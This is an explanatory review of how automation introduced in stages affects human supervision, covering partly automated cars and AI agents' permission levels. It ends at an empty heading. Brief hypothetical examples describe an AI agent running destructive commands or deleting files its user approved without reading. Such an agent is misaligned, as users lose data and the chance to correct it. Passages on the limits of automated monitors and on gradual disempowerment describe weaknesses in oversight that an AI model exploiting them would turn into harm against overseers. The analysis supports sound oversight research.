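# Automation introduced in steps and the erosion of human oversight: evidence from driving and AI agents

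## What it means to hand over a task in steps

Machines often take over skilled work a piece at a time. The person who used to do the whole job does less of it and becomes a supervisor, who watches the automated system and has to step in when it fails. Drivers of partly automated cars do this, as do people who use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or using other tools. Researchers in both fields worry that people supervise worse as the machine does more. Much less research has examined whether the gradual handover is itself to blame, in which case introducing the automation all at once would avoid the problem.

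A driver might buy three cars over ten years. The first has adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead. The second adds lane centering, so the car steers as well. The third lets her take her hands off the wheel on certain highways. Each car leaves her less to do, but she has the same duty to watch the road. General Motors has sold a hands-free system, Super Cruise, since 2017. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reported that its drivers must keep their eyes on the road and that the company plans an eyes-off version for 2028. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, described a Mercedes system that drives through a city from starting point to destination while the person behind the wheel still keeps both hands on it and supervises.

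Giving a system more functions or permissions in successive stages, while the same people supervise it, is a stepwise rollout.

### Who steers, who watches, who responds

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, publishes the usual vocabulary for such stages in cars. Its *J3016* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels by how the driver and the system divide the work.

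| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Responding when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | System, within set conditions | System | System |
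| 5, full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Old-fashioned cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to anything outside the car. Adaptive cruise control or lane centering alone is Level 1, and the two together are Level 2. Hands-free driving with eyes on the road is also Level 2, because the definition depends on who watches the road, not on where the driver's hands are.

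In the table, the entries for steering change gradually across the levels, but the entries for watching change only once, between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a public chart from the US road safety regulator, describes Levels 0, 1 and 2 with the same words, "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over promptly when the car signals, and must also react to an obvious breakdown such as a broken suspension. At Level 4, the person is a passenger and may sleep.

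If anything, the driver's duty grows a little as automation increases to Level 2, because the driver must watch the system as well as the road. The system cannot recognise every event it may encounter. *J3016* gives the example of a driver who notices that adaptive cruise control is failing to keep its distance in a curve, and brakes. Many people now have this duty, since manufacturers have put Level 2 systems on millions of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

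A level describes how the manufacturer designed the system to be used, though, and people do not always use it that way. SAE International still considers someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car responsible for taking over. It also classes a prototype as Level 4 if its maker intends it for Level 4, even while a test driver sits in it, ready to brake. That test driver does much the same work as the owner of a Level 2 car, so the level alone does not show whether anyone is supervising.

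### The permission ladder for AI agents

Agents have no equivalent standard, but a common set of four levels has emerged, and coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI both offer versions of it. At the first level, the agent stops before each consequential action and shows an approval prompt, a request that the user allow that one action. At the second, the user gives standing permission for some commands, which then run on auto-approve. At the third, another AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. At the fourth, neither the user nor a model reviews the agent's actions.

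These steps are settings that can change while the agent stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The approver steps in only when the agent cannot proceed alone, for example when it needs a password or sign-off on a consequential action. The observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop. The paper lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at the approver level.

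Unlike a car at highway speed, an agent at the lowest level of automation waits for the user's answer. The approval prompt guarantees the user a chance to intervene, so oversight fails when the user does not read or understand the prompt. Standing permission removes that guarantee, and the user reviews changes only after the agent has made them.

The other difference is that no step for agents clearly marks where the user may stop watching, as the line between Levels 2 and 3 does for drivers. Anthropic warns that automated review, which looks like such a point, "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace users' own review of sensitive operations. A user who relies on automated review therefore keeps part of the duty to oversee the agent but gets few occasions to exercise it, roughly like a hands-free driver. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026)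 also points out that the same person is trying to get work done with the agent while overseeing it.

### Oversight gaps and the miss rate

An oversight gap occurs when the system needs human correction and the responsible person is not able or not ready to give it. The definition has two parts because supervision involves both monitoring and intervention, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats separately. In this framework, monitoring depends on whether the signs of trouble are visible, timely and noticed, while intervention requires the opportunity, capability and resources to stop or change what the system is doing.

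A person supervising automation can miss a problem, respond too late, or lack the skill to correct it. Suppose the lane markings fade and a partially automated car drifts toward a barrier. One driver is looking at a phone and never sees the drift. Another looks up and understands, but grabs the wheel a second too late to steer clear. A third sees the drift in time but has hardly steered by hand for a year, and swerves into the next lane. The user of an AI agent can likewise approve a destructive command without reading it, find it in the log after the files are gone, or read it carefully but no longer be able to tell what it does. More alerts might help the driver who is looking at a phone, but they would not help the one who has lost the skill. Skill loss also takes a long time to develop, so an hour-long experiment will not detect it, however serious the problem is.

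The miss rate is the share of system failures needing human correction that the supervisor does not catch in time. If 20 such failures occur and the supervisor catches 17 in time, the miss rate is 15%. It is the most direct measure of supervision, but it can mislead on its own, because a driver who often brakes when nothing is wrong can still have a miss rate of zero.

Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which also counts false alarms, the occasions when the supervisor intervened and nothing was wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. With $H$ the share of errors caught (one minus the miss rate), $F$ the share of sound items wrongly changed, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the function that converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, the two quantities of interest are

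$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the person tells errors from sound work, and $c$ measures how reluctant the person is to step in. Suppose a supervisor at first catches 90% of failures and intervenes needlessly 10% of the time, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.6 and a $c$ of zero. Months later the same supervisor catches only 70%. If needless interventions have fallen to 2%, $d'$ is still about 2.6 but $c$ has risen to about 0.8, so the supervisor can still tell good work from bad but has become more reluctant to intervene. If needless interventions have stayed at 10%, $d'$ has dropped to about 1.8, and the supervisor has become worse at recognizing errors. The miss rate has tripled in both cases, so a study needs to report needless interventions as well as misses to show which change occurred.

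### Level, time and path

Suppose the driver with three cars misses more failures in the third car than in the first. At least three things changed between the two measurements, and any of them could be the cause.

The effect of level is the change in supervision caused by how much of the task is currently automated. Researchers can see it by comparing drivers who use adaptive cruise control with drivers who also have lane centering, after equally long practice with each. The effect of time is the change in supervision caused by how long a person has worked with the system at one level. Researchers can see it by comparing the same driver in her first week with lane centering and in her sixth month, with no new function added in between.

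The effect of path is the change caused by reaching a level of automation gradually rather than all at once. Suppose two people both run their agents under automated review today. One spent months approving every action, then allowed some commands to run without approval, then switched to automated review. The other used automated review from the first session, as new users of Anthropic's coding agent now can. If one now supervises better than the other and they are otherwise alike, the difference is an effect of path.

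In an ordinary rollout, by the time drivers reach the hands-free stage, more of the task is automated, they have had longer to get used to automation, and they have come up through earlier stages. Because these three factors change together, a decline in attention from the first stage to the last would be expected whether the path through the stages mattered a great deal or not at all.

The practical advice depends on whether drivers become inattentive because of the level of automation or because they reached it in stages. If the level is the cause, a driver who goes straight from a manual car to hands-free driving will end up just as inattentive as one who got there in stages, and skipping the stages gains nothing. Introducing automation in one step would be better for the supervisor only if the stages themselves made people less attentive. The stages could also help by teaching people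 something useful.

### The comparison that would isolate path

The ideal test randomly assigns people to two groups and brings both to the same level of automation, one in stages and the other at once. Both groups get the same total experience and then face the same failure without warning. Random assignment is needed because, if people chose for themselves, those who trust the system most would probably widen its permissions first. The comparison would then reflect differences in trust as much as the way automation was introduced.

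"Equal total experience" is hard to arrange. Suppose the stepwise group drives 10 hours with adaptive cruise control, 10 with lane centering added and 10 hands-free, while the at-once group drives 20 hours by hand and then 10 hands-free. Both groups then have 30 hours at the wheel and 10 at the final level, and they differ only in how they spent the first 20, which is the contrast the test needs. But the stepwise group has had three times as many hours with automation of any kind. Giving the at-once group 30 hands-free hours instead would fix that, but it would then have spent three times as long at the final level, and that extra time could explain a difference between the groups. The best solution is to run all three groups. If the stepwise drivers miss more failures than those who came straight from manual driving, but no more than those with 30 hands-free hours, then the total amount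 of automated driving becomes a likelier explanation than the stages.

Such a test would also need many drivers. A driver surprised by a failure will probably watch more closely afterwards, so each participant provides only one clean observation. If the true miss rates were 30% with stages and 20% without, the test would need roughly 290 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. With 50 per group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

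How much a study of real drivers or agent users can show about the effect of the steps therefore depends on how closely it matches this comparison. An experiment that compares manual and automated driving in a single session measures the effect of the level of automation, while a study that follows owners of one unchanged system for months measures the effect of time. Either can show that people supervise poorly without showing that the steps caused it.

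Handing over a task "in one step" can mean two things. It can mean giving a supervisor the full system at once, as when someone trades in a car with no automation for one that drives hands-free. The ideal test applies directly here because there is still a supervisor. It can also mean removing the supervisor's role altogether, as driverless taxis at Level 4 do for the people inside them. The SAE scheme doesn't rule out such a jump. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the standard's first edition, presents the levels as a "step-wise progression" and adds that they "imply no particular order of market introduction". But if no one in the car has to watch, there are no supervisor's misses to count. A driverless taxi's excellent safety record is therefore evidence that the machine can do without a supervisor on those roads, but not that a person handed the full system on the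 first day would supervise it any better than one who got there by stages.

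## Why steps might weaken supervision, and why they might not

Most reasons to expect people to supervise automation badly apply whether or not it is introduced in steps. Bainbridge (1983) set out the best known of them in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about the operators of industrial plants. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

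### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. Takeovers are also usually needed when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary manual control. The operator must also know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over in seconds can't do this.

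Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge, citing vigilance research published in 1950, held that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can write numbers down without taking them in. Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions as they happen "an impossible task" for a person if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can.

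These problems depend on the level of automation and on time, not on whether the automation arrived in steps. Attention lapses because failures are rare at the current level, and skill fades over months of disuse. One of Bainbridge's remarks, however, favours steps. She suggested that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, raised the same worry about offices where AI agents take over the routine tasks on which junior staff used to learn. Someone who starts with the full system may never acquire the skills that experienced operators gradually lose.

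Skill loss is hard to prove. According to de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, a proof would need one group that gives up the automation for a long period and another that keeps using it, which is hard to arrange. The existing evidence is mostly correlational. Short-haul pilots, for instance, flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups also flew different aircraft. In a laboratory study from 1958, people practised holding a model plane steady against disturbances and then stopped for a year or two. When they resumed, they performed worse for about 15 minutes before recovering. That is quick for regaining a skill, but too slow for a driver who has a few seconds to react when the car is leaving its lane.

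### Trust and its memory

Trust could weaken supervision even when the person's skill is intact. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, describes a feedback loop. People mostly have to rely on a system to see how it behaves, and they trust it more when it behaves well. They then check it less often, so their trust can keep growing even if faults occur now and then. This loop develops over time, whether or not the automation is introduced in steps.

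Whether the path matters as well depends on how long trust remembers. Lee and See reported that trust changes roughly as a first-order differential equation would predict, and that a time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on an automatic controller. The simplest equation of that type is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau},$$

where $T$ is the operator's trust, $C$ is the trust that the system's current performance would justify, and $\tau$ sets how slowly trust adjusts. Under this equation history fades. Suppose two operators start with different amounts of trust and then have identical experience. After a time of $3\tau$, only about 5% of the difference remains. A driver who came up through stages and one who did not would soon trust the car equally.

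Lee and See described one way that the path to automation could have a lasting effect. An operator who switches an automatic controller off can no longer see how well it works, so someone who distrusts it early may never find out that it has improved. In the experiments Lee and See reviewed, people placed less trust in a system that had started out unreliable, even after its reliability rose. If the early versions in a stepwise rollout are visibly flawed, the people who used them may stay warier than newcomers, which would help supervision as long as they keep using the system. If the early functions are easy ones that work almost perfectly, people may extend their trust to a harder function that has not proved as reliable. Trust does not always carry over between functions, though. A fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar but independent ones, so trust in a car's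 speed control need not spread to its steering.

For AI agents, a higher level of automation may even improve supervision. The lowest step on the permission ladder produces the most approval prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Mitchell and colleagues described the resulting approval fatigue, in which users keep accepting prompts after they have stopped reading them closely. Tomašev and colleagues used a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of requests that a person lets through without thinking, and warned that overseers who get too many verification requests may approve them by habit. If so, putting routine commands on auto-approve could help, because the few prompts that remain would be worth reading.

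### Small changes and shifting standards

Only a few mechanisms would make the steps themselves weaken supervision. In the simplest, people adjust their supervision when they notice a change, and small changes go unnoticed. Suppose a user reconsiders how closely to check an agent only when the amount of work it does unsupervised grows by more than 20% at once. Ten successive increases of 10% would multiply that amount by 2.6 without the user reconsidering, whereas a single increase of the same total size would make them do so. Bainbridge noticed a similar effect in automatic controllers, which can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it grows too large to correct.

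This mechanism requires steps that are small and draw little attention. If a carmaker announces each new function and explains what the driver must still watch for, drivers get several occasions to rethink their habits rather than the one a single launch would give. The argument therefore applies better to a user who widens an AI agent's permissions one command at a time than to a driver who trades in one car for another.

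The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, though the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable and flew again. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this normalization of deviance. She stressed that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules.

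Normalization of deviance differs from growing trust because it changes the standard people hold the machine to, not just their estimate of how well it works. It also requires warning signs that end harmlessly, such as a car drifting over the line on an empty road or an agent deleting a folder nobody needed. But the shuttle was not becoming more automated from flight to flight, so Vaughan's case shows an effect of time at a roughly constant level of automation. The steps themselves would matter only if people approved each new one by the standard they had loosened during the last. The harm might then appear more in a decision to take the next step too soon than in reduced attention.

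Steps can also cause mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which functions the system is currently performing. De Winter and colleagues noted that such errors become more likely when a system has many modes and switches between them automatically. A driver who has used several versions of a system has more modes to mix up, but a newcomer has less practice telling the current car's modes apart.

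### A simple model of the risk

Even if supervision does get worse, a step can still make people safer, because the machine may improve by more than the supervisor declines. Let $f$ be the number of failures needing human correction per 1,000 miles and $m$ the miss rate. Then

$$\text{uncaught failures per 1,000 miles} = f \times m,$$

and a step lowers the risk only if $m$ grows by a smaller factor than $f$ falls. The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Where there is no supervisor, every failure goes uncaught, so $m$ is 100%.

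| Invented example | $f$ | $m$ | Uncaught failures per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system, attentive supervisor | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Better system, inattentive supervisor | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Mature driverless system | 0.01 | No supervisor | 0.01 |
| Driverless system released too early | 0.3 | No supervisor | 0.3 |

From the first row to the second, the system becomes ten times more reliable but the supervisor misses twenty times as large a share of its failures, so the risk doubles. The mature driverless system is far safer than either. The driverless system released too early has the highest risk of the four, although it fails less than a third as often as the supervised system in the second row. Removing the supervisor reduces risk only when the machine alone fails less often than the machine and the person together, which in this example means when $f$ is below 0.2.

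A miss rate that rises as failures become rarer need not be a mistake on the supervisor's part. Lee and See mentioned the view that people monitor sensibly when they balance the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. A small extension of the model shows where that leads. Suppose that a supervisor who pays attention $a$ has a miss rate of $e^{-a}$, that each unit of attention costs $k$ in effort, and that each uncaught failure costs the supervisor $L$. The supervisor then wants to minimise

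$$fLe^{-a} + ka,$$

and the best choice gives $m = k/(fL)$, so that $f \times m = k/L$ whatever the value of $f$. With $k/L$ at 0.1, the supervisor misses 1% of failures when $f$ is 10 and 10% when $f$ is 1. The better machine saves the supervisor effort but makes nobody safer, until failures become so rare that watching is no longer worthwhile and the risk starts to fall with $f$. De Winter and colleagues gave a historical parallel: after ships got radar in the mid-twentieth century, they sailed faster. If other people bear most of the harm, $L$ is small for the supervisor and the constant risk is higher.

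This calculation predicts that the supervisor would miss 10% of failures, but the second row of the table shows 20%. Overtrust or lapses of attention might explain the difference. The remaining failures may also be harder for a person to recognise, because engineers tend to fix the common and obvious ones first. If so, $m$ rises even when the supervisor watches as closely as before. Bainbridge made the same point about tasks in general, arguing that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and can make the difficult parts harder.

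### The case for steps

The model treats each stage as permanent, so it understates the value of stepwise rollouts, in which people take the early steps partly to learn how to take the later ones. OpenAI has argued for this approach to AI for several years, calling it iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, as "better than a sudden one". In OpenAI's view, releasing weaker systems first would show developers how the systems behave in real use, limit the harm from mistakes, and give governments time to write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. The company wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

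OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* based the argument on a view of how AI progresses. If AGI arrived as a sudden leap, developers would learn little from weaker systems and should treat each one with exaggerated caution. If it arrives as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems, the best way to prepare for the next system is to study the current one in use. The company acknowledged that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the strategy and still counted it among the most important things the company had figured out, though he added that it was not the company's only safety strategy.

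Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how the company told this story. In 2019 OpenAI had first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, and it later cited that decision as an example of its old, excessive caution. Brundage replied that the staged release had itself been iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He also argued that the company's framing favoured release unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He was disputing who has to prove what before the next step, and a developer can accept the case for gradual release while requiring proof of safety at every stage. OpenAI has since moved some way in that direction. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, called for limits on how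 capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal would require labs to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

A similar argument supports gradual driver assistance. De Winter, arguing one side of the debate in a paper with Petermeijer and Abbink, pointed out that cruise control led to systems that can brake a car to a halt, which led in turn to systems that steer. Investigators examine the serious crashes, and engineers remove the faults they find. He argued that people are already dying in great numbers on the roads, mostly through human error, and that more would die while we waited for a perfect machine. Drivers may also learn from each step, because people need to rely on a system to discover how it behaves. Feeling adaptive cruise control brake too late in a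 curve would teach a driver about that limitation more vividly than a manual.

The model can estimate how much learning would make up for the failures a middle stage adds. Suppose drivers cover 10 million miles with the invented system, which has 0.2 uncaught failures per 1,000 miles, instead of staying with the basic system, which has 0.1. That adds 1,000 uncaught failures. Every 1,000 miles later driven in the mature driverless system instead of the basic one prevents 0.09. The middle stage therefore breaks even if what engineers learn from it brings the driverless system forward by enough time for people to travel about 11 million miles in it. In a country where people drive that far in minutes, even a modest amount of learning could justify a fairly bad middle stage, as long as the learning depends on that stage.

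However, some of what developers learn from deployment depends on the same human attention that may be declining. If a developer measures progress by how often supervisors step in, the count in the invented example falls from 9.9 to 0.8 interventions per 1,000 miles. The machine appears to have become about twelve times better, when it has become ten times better and the uncaught failures have doubled. Crashes are noticed even when no one is supervising, but an agent's inconspicuous error in a spreadsheet may not be.

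### The case for skipping the supervised middle

If people cannot supervise highly reliable automation, one response is to stop asking them to. Bainbridge took this position for processes that can go wrong within seconds and without warning. She wrote that such a process needs a reliable automatic response whatever the cost, and that engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. De Winter made a related argument, noting that high-speed trains and nuclear power plants keep their operators out of the control loop in critical situations because people respond slowly and unreliably. Some writers on driving have urged manufacturers to "skip Level 3", in which drivers are on standby. Google gave up on driver assistance in favour of fully driverless cars for a similar reason.

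The argument also has a moral side, because a driver who remains legally responsible for a system that is nearly impossible to supervise takes the blame for failures that the design made likely. Tomašev and colleagues used the term "moral crumple zone" for this role, in which a person has little real control over an outcome and is there mainly to absorb liability.

Developers that skip partial automation still have to discover how the machine fails, though. A company that sells no partly automated cars has to test its driverless ones, usually with employees at the wheel, who do the job that the company considers too hard for the public. Abbink noted that developers of supposedly driverless cars had to suspend work early in the COVID-19 pandemic because their test drivers could not come in. The company can train test drivers and rotate their shifts, but there are fewer of them than customers,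 so they cover far fewer miles and rare failures take longer to appear. Skipping partial automation replaces many casual supervisors with a few professional ones, and the company must then decide when to remove them. The last row of the table shows what happens if it does so too early.

### Sharing control or trading it

Both cases assume that the machine and the person take turns, one acting while the other watches or waits. Engineers call this traded control. Under shared control, both work on the same task together. In a car, the steering wheel usually pushes gently toward the path the computer has calculated, while the driver keeps steering and can overrule the push without switching anything off. Abbink and de Winter debated the two approaches in front of students for about ten years before publishing their disagreement.

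Abbink argued that the problems Bainbridge identified come from trading control, not from automation itself. In his view, a driver who shares control and feels the automation's intended steering through the wheel stays involved, notices when it is wrong and keeps practising. He cited a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while those who had handed over the steering reacted too late. He concluded that designers should use shared control as long as the law holds the driver responsible, and switch to traded control once manufacturers are willing to accept responsibility.

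De Winter replied that shared control helps drivers little and still allows their errors. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed from the lane centre by an average of 7.4 centimetres with the guiding forces and 8.7 centimetres without them. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 kilometres per hour against 106, which might cancel the benefit. And when the computer steers to change lanes but the driver wants to stay, they pull the wheel in opposite directions.

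His strongest numbers came from a simulator experiment on emergency steering around a pedestrian. He assumed that the automation would steer correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Per 1,000 emergencies, he expected 10 collisions if the automation steered alone, 55 if it shared control with strong guiding forces and 228 with weak ones. In the terms of the risk model, the automation alone has an $f$ of 10 per 1,000 emergencies and an $m$ of 100%, yet it still has the fewest collisions because drivers who share control add errors. But the experiment disconnected the steering wheel while the automation was acting. The result therefore supports removing the driver from control for the few seconds of an emergency, but not having someone supervise for hours and then take over, which is the kind of traded control that Abbink was attacking.

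Petermeijer, the third author, hypothesized that whether traded or shared control works better depends on the surroundings. On a simple road such as a highway, he suggested, the machine can usually warn the driver well in advance, so traded control works. In a busier setting, the machine may fail without warning, but under shared control the driver is already steering and can respond at once. He also doubted one of Abbink's central claims, because a driver who has used shared control for a long time might keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

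Shared control allows a different kind of step, in which designers strengthen the guiding forces a little with each version while the driver keeps steering and so stays in practice. This should keep the miss rate low for longer if weak supervision comes from having nothing to do. But if it comes from trusting a machine that is usually right, drivers will relax their grip anyway.

### When no single person is the supervisor

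*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing people with AI in steps could weaken human influence over whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even when formal checks such as elections work badly. If AI systems gradually replace people in these roles, that influence shrinks, even if no AI system tries to seize power. The losses could reinforce one another. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to protect people's say over the economy.

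Citizens in this account resemble an inattentive driver only loosely. A driver has a defined duty and should step in at identifiable moments, so researchers can count misses. Nobody has the job of watching the whole economy, and people may disagree about whether a given change is a failure. Citizens could also see what was happening and still be unable to stop it, because the institutions no longer needed their cooperation. Their oversight gap would be a lack of power to intervene rather than a lack of attention. More alertness would help them only if they acted on it before they lost their influence.

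Kulveit's argument does not favour doing everything at once either, because a sudden replacement of human labour would remove the same influence and leave less time to object. Kulveit disagrees with OpenAI about what happens between the steps. OpenAI says the intervals let institutions learn and adapt, while Kulveit says each step can leave institutions less able, or less willing, to refuse the next.

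### Where the accounts disagree

The ideal test described earlier would distinguish between many of these accounts, at least for a single supervisor. The table shows how often, under each account, the stepwise drivers would be expected to miss a failure at the end, compared with the group that came straight from manual driving and the group that drove hands-free for all 30 hours.

| If this account is right | Stepwise drivers compared with those who came from manual driving | Stepwise drivers compared with those who were hands-free throughout |
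|---|---|---|
| Rare failures dull attention at the current level | Same | Same |
| Trust builds up over all automated driving | More misses | Fewer misses |
| Skill fades with disuse | More misses, given enough time | Fewer misses, given enough time |
| Small changes pass unnoticed | More misses | More misses |
| Early stages teach the system's limits | Fewer misses | Fewer misses |
| Faults in early versions leave lasting wariness | Fewer misses | Fewer misses |

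Only the account based on unnoticed changes predicts that the stepwise drivers will do worse than both other groups, and that result would be the clearest sign that the steps themselves do harm. This account also predicts that announcing each step clearly would shrink the difference, which researchers could easily test. Announcements should do little for drivers whose skill has faded, and researchers could recognise those drivers because they would see the problem in time but handle it badly.

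Widening an AI agent's permissions for the first time could reduce approval fatigue, but it could also make users less attentive because failures are rare. If fatigue matters more, users who no longer have to approve harmless commands should catch a larger share of the dangerous ones that still need approval. If inattention matters more, they will probably lose touch with what the agent is doing and catch a smaller share of its errors. Both could happen in the same user, so a study would have to count errors in actions that still need approval separately from errors in actions that no longer do.

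## Laboratory and simulator experiments

In a typical experiment on supervision, people work with an automated system for about an hour, the system fails, and researchers record how well the people cope. Most of these experiments test the effect of level by comparing larger and smaller amounts of automation. Fewer test the effect of time, and the evidence on the effect of path is only indirect.

### The lumberjack effect

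The broadest evidence on the level of automation comes from a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) restated its main result (DOA stands for degree of automation). When the automation worked, people with more of it performed better and found the work less demanding. When it failed, they performed worse than people with less of it and had a poorer idea of what the system was doing. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

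The experiments ranged from flying to process control and measured performance in too many ways for a simple average. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, once by how much the machine did and once by how well people performed. If the difference between two conditions was not statistically significant, they counted it as a tie. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how far two such rankings agree. Leaving ties aside,

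$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of conditions that come in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ is the number that come in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average $\tau$ with the amount of automation |
|---|---|---|
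| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the differences were. A rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% would count as much as a rise from 10% to 60%, as long as both were significant. So the meta-analysis doesn't estimate the factor by which misses grow, and that factor determines whether a step makes people safer. The evidence on failures is also fairly thin. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. If they had tested for effects in both directions, the benefit while the automation worked would be the only result in the table to pass the usual 5% threshold.

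They also looked for the point on the scale where performance after a failure drops most. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, for instance, software might flag an abnormal reading, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. Six of the experiments compared systems that leave the choice of action to people with systems that make the choice for them. Only two of the six, both run by members of the same team, measured performance after a failure, and their average $\tau$ was −0.90. The researchers' explanation was that people lose awareness of the situation when they no longer choose the actions themselves.

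If there is a boundary at that point, cars and AI agents cross it early. Level 1 adaptive cruise control already decides when to brake, and an agent that asks for approval before each command has already chosen the command. The largest loss might therefore come well before hands-free driving or auto-approve.

### The dispute over professional operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) examined the other four separately and found little sign of the lumberjack effect. Airline pilots in a full simulator did perform better with more automation. Air traffic controllers and one group of military personnel showed no effect on any measure. Another military group, routing drones in a simulator, performed worse with more automation even while it was working. Only the experiment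 with the controllers tested performance after the automation failed, so the claim that failures do more harm at higher levels of automation was tested only once among people other than students.

After twenty years of studying complex control rooms in realistic simulators, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that levels of automation were a useful idea there. They cited a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written strict levels into their cockpit policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in different combinations, which cannot be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. Jamieson and Skraaning wondered whether the SAE levels for cars would work any better.

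A year later, Jamieson and Skraaning published an experiment using a simulated nuclear power plant. Professional crews worked through test procedures with a computerised assistant, which had one manual setting and three degrees of automation, and then had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than the others and scored higher on a test of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

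Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation had kept working when the valve failed. An assistant that is working properly should help a crew manage a fault in the plant, and a more capable one might help more. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or gives bad advice. They also objected that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and no measure of routine performance. In the awareness test, operators identified which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own answers to the researchers also suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop.

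The point about the valve matters most for supervision, because the assistant in this experiment never needed correcting. But Wickens and colleagues acknowledged that their meta-analysis included few professionals doing realistic work, and they called its application to real workplaces an open issue. The effect of the level of automation on failures therefore has moderate support among students with a few hours' training, but researchers have hardly tested it among professionals.

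### Twenty minutes with a steady machine

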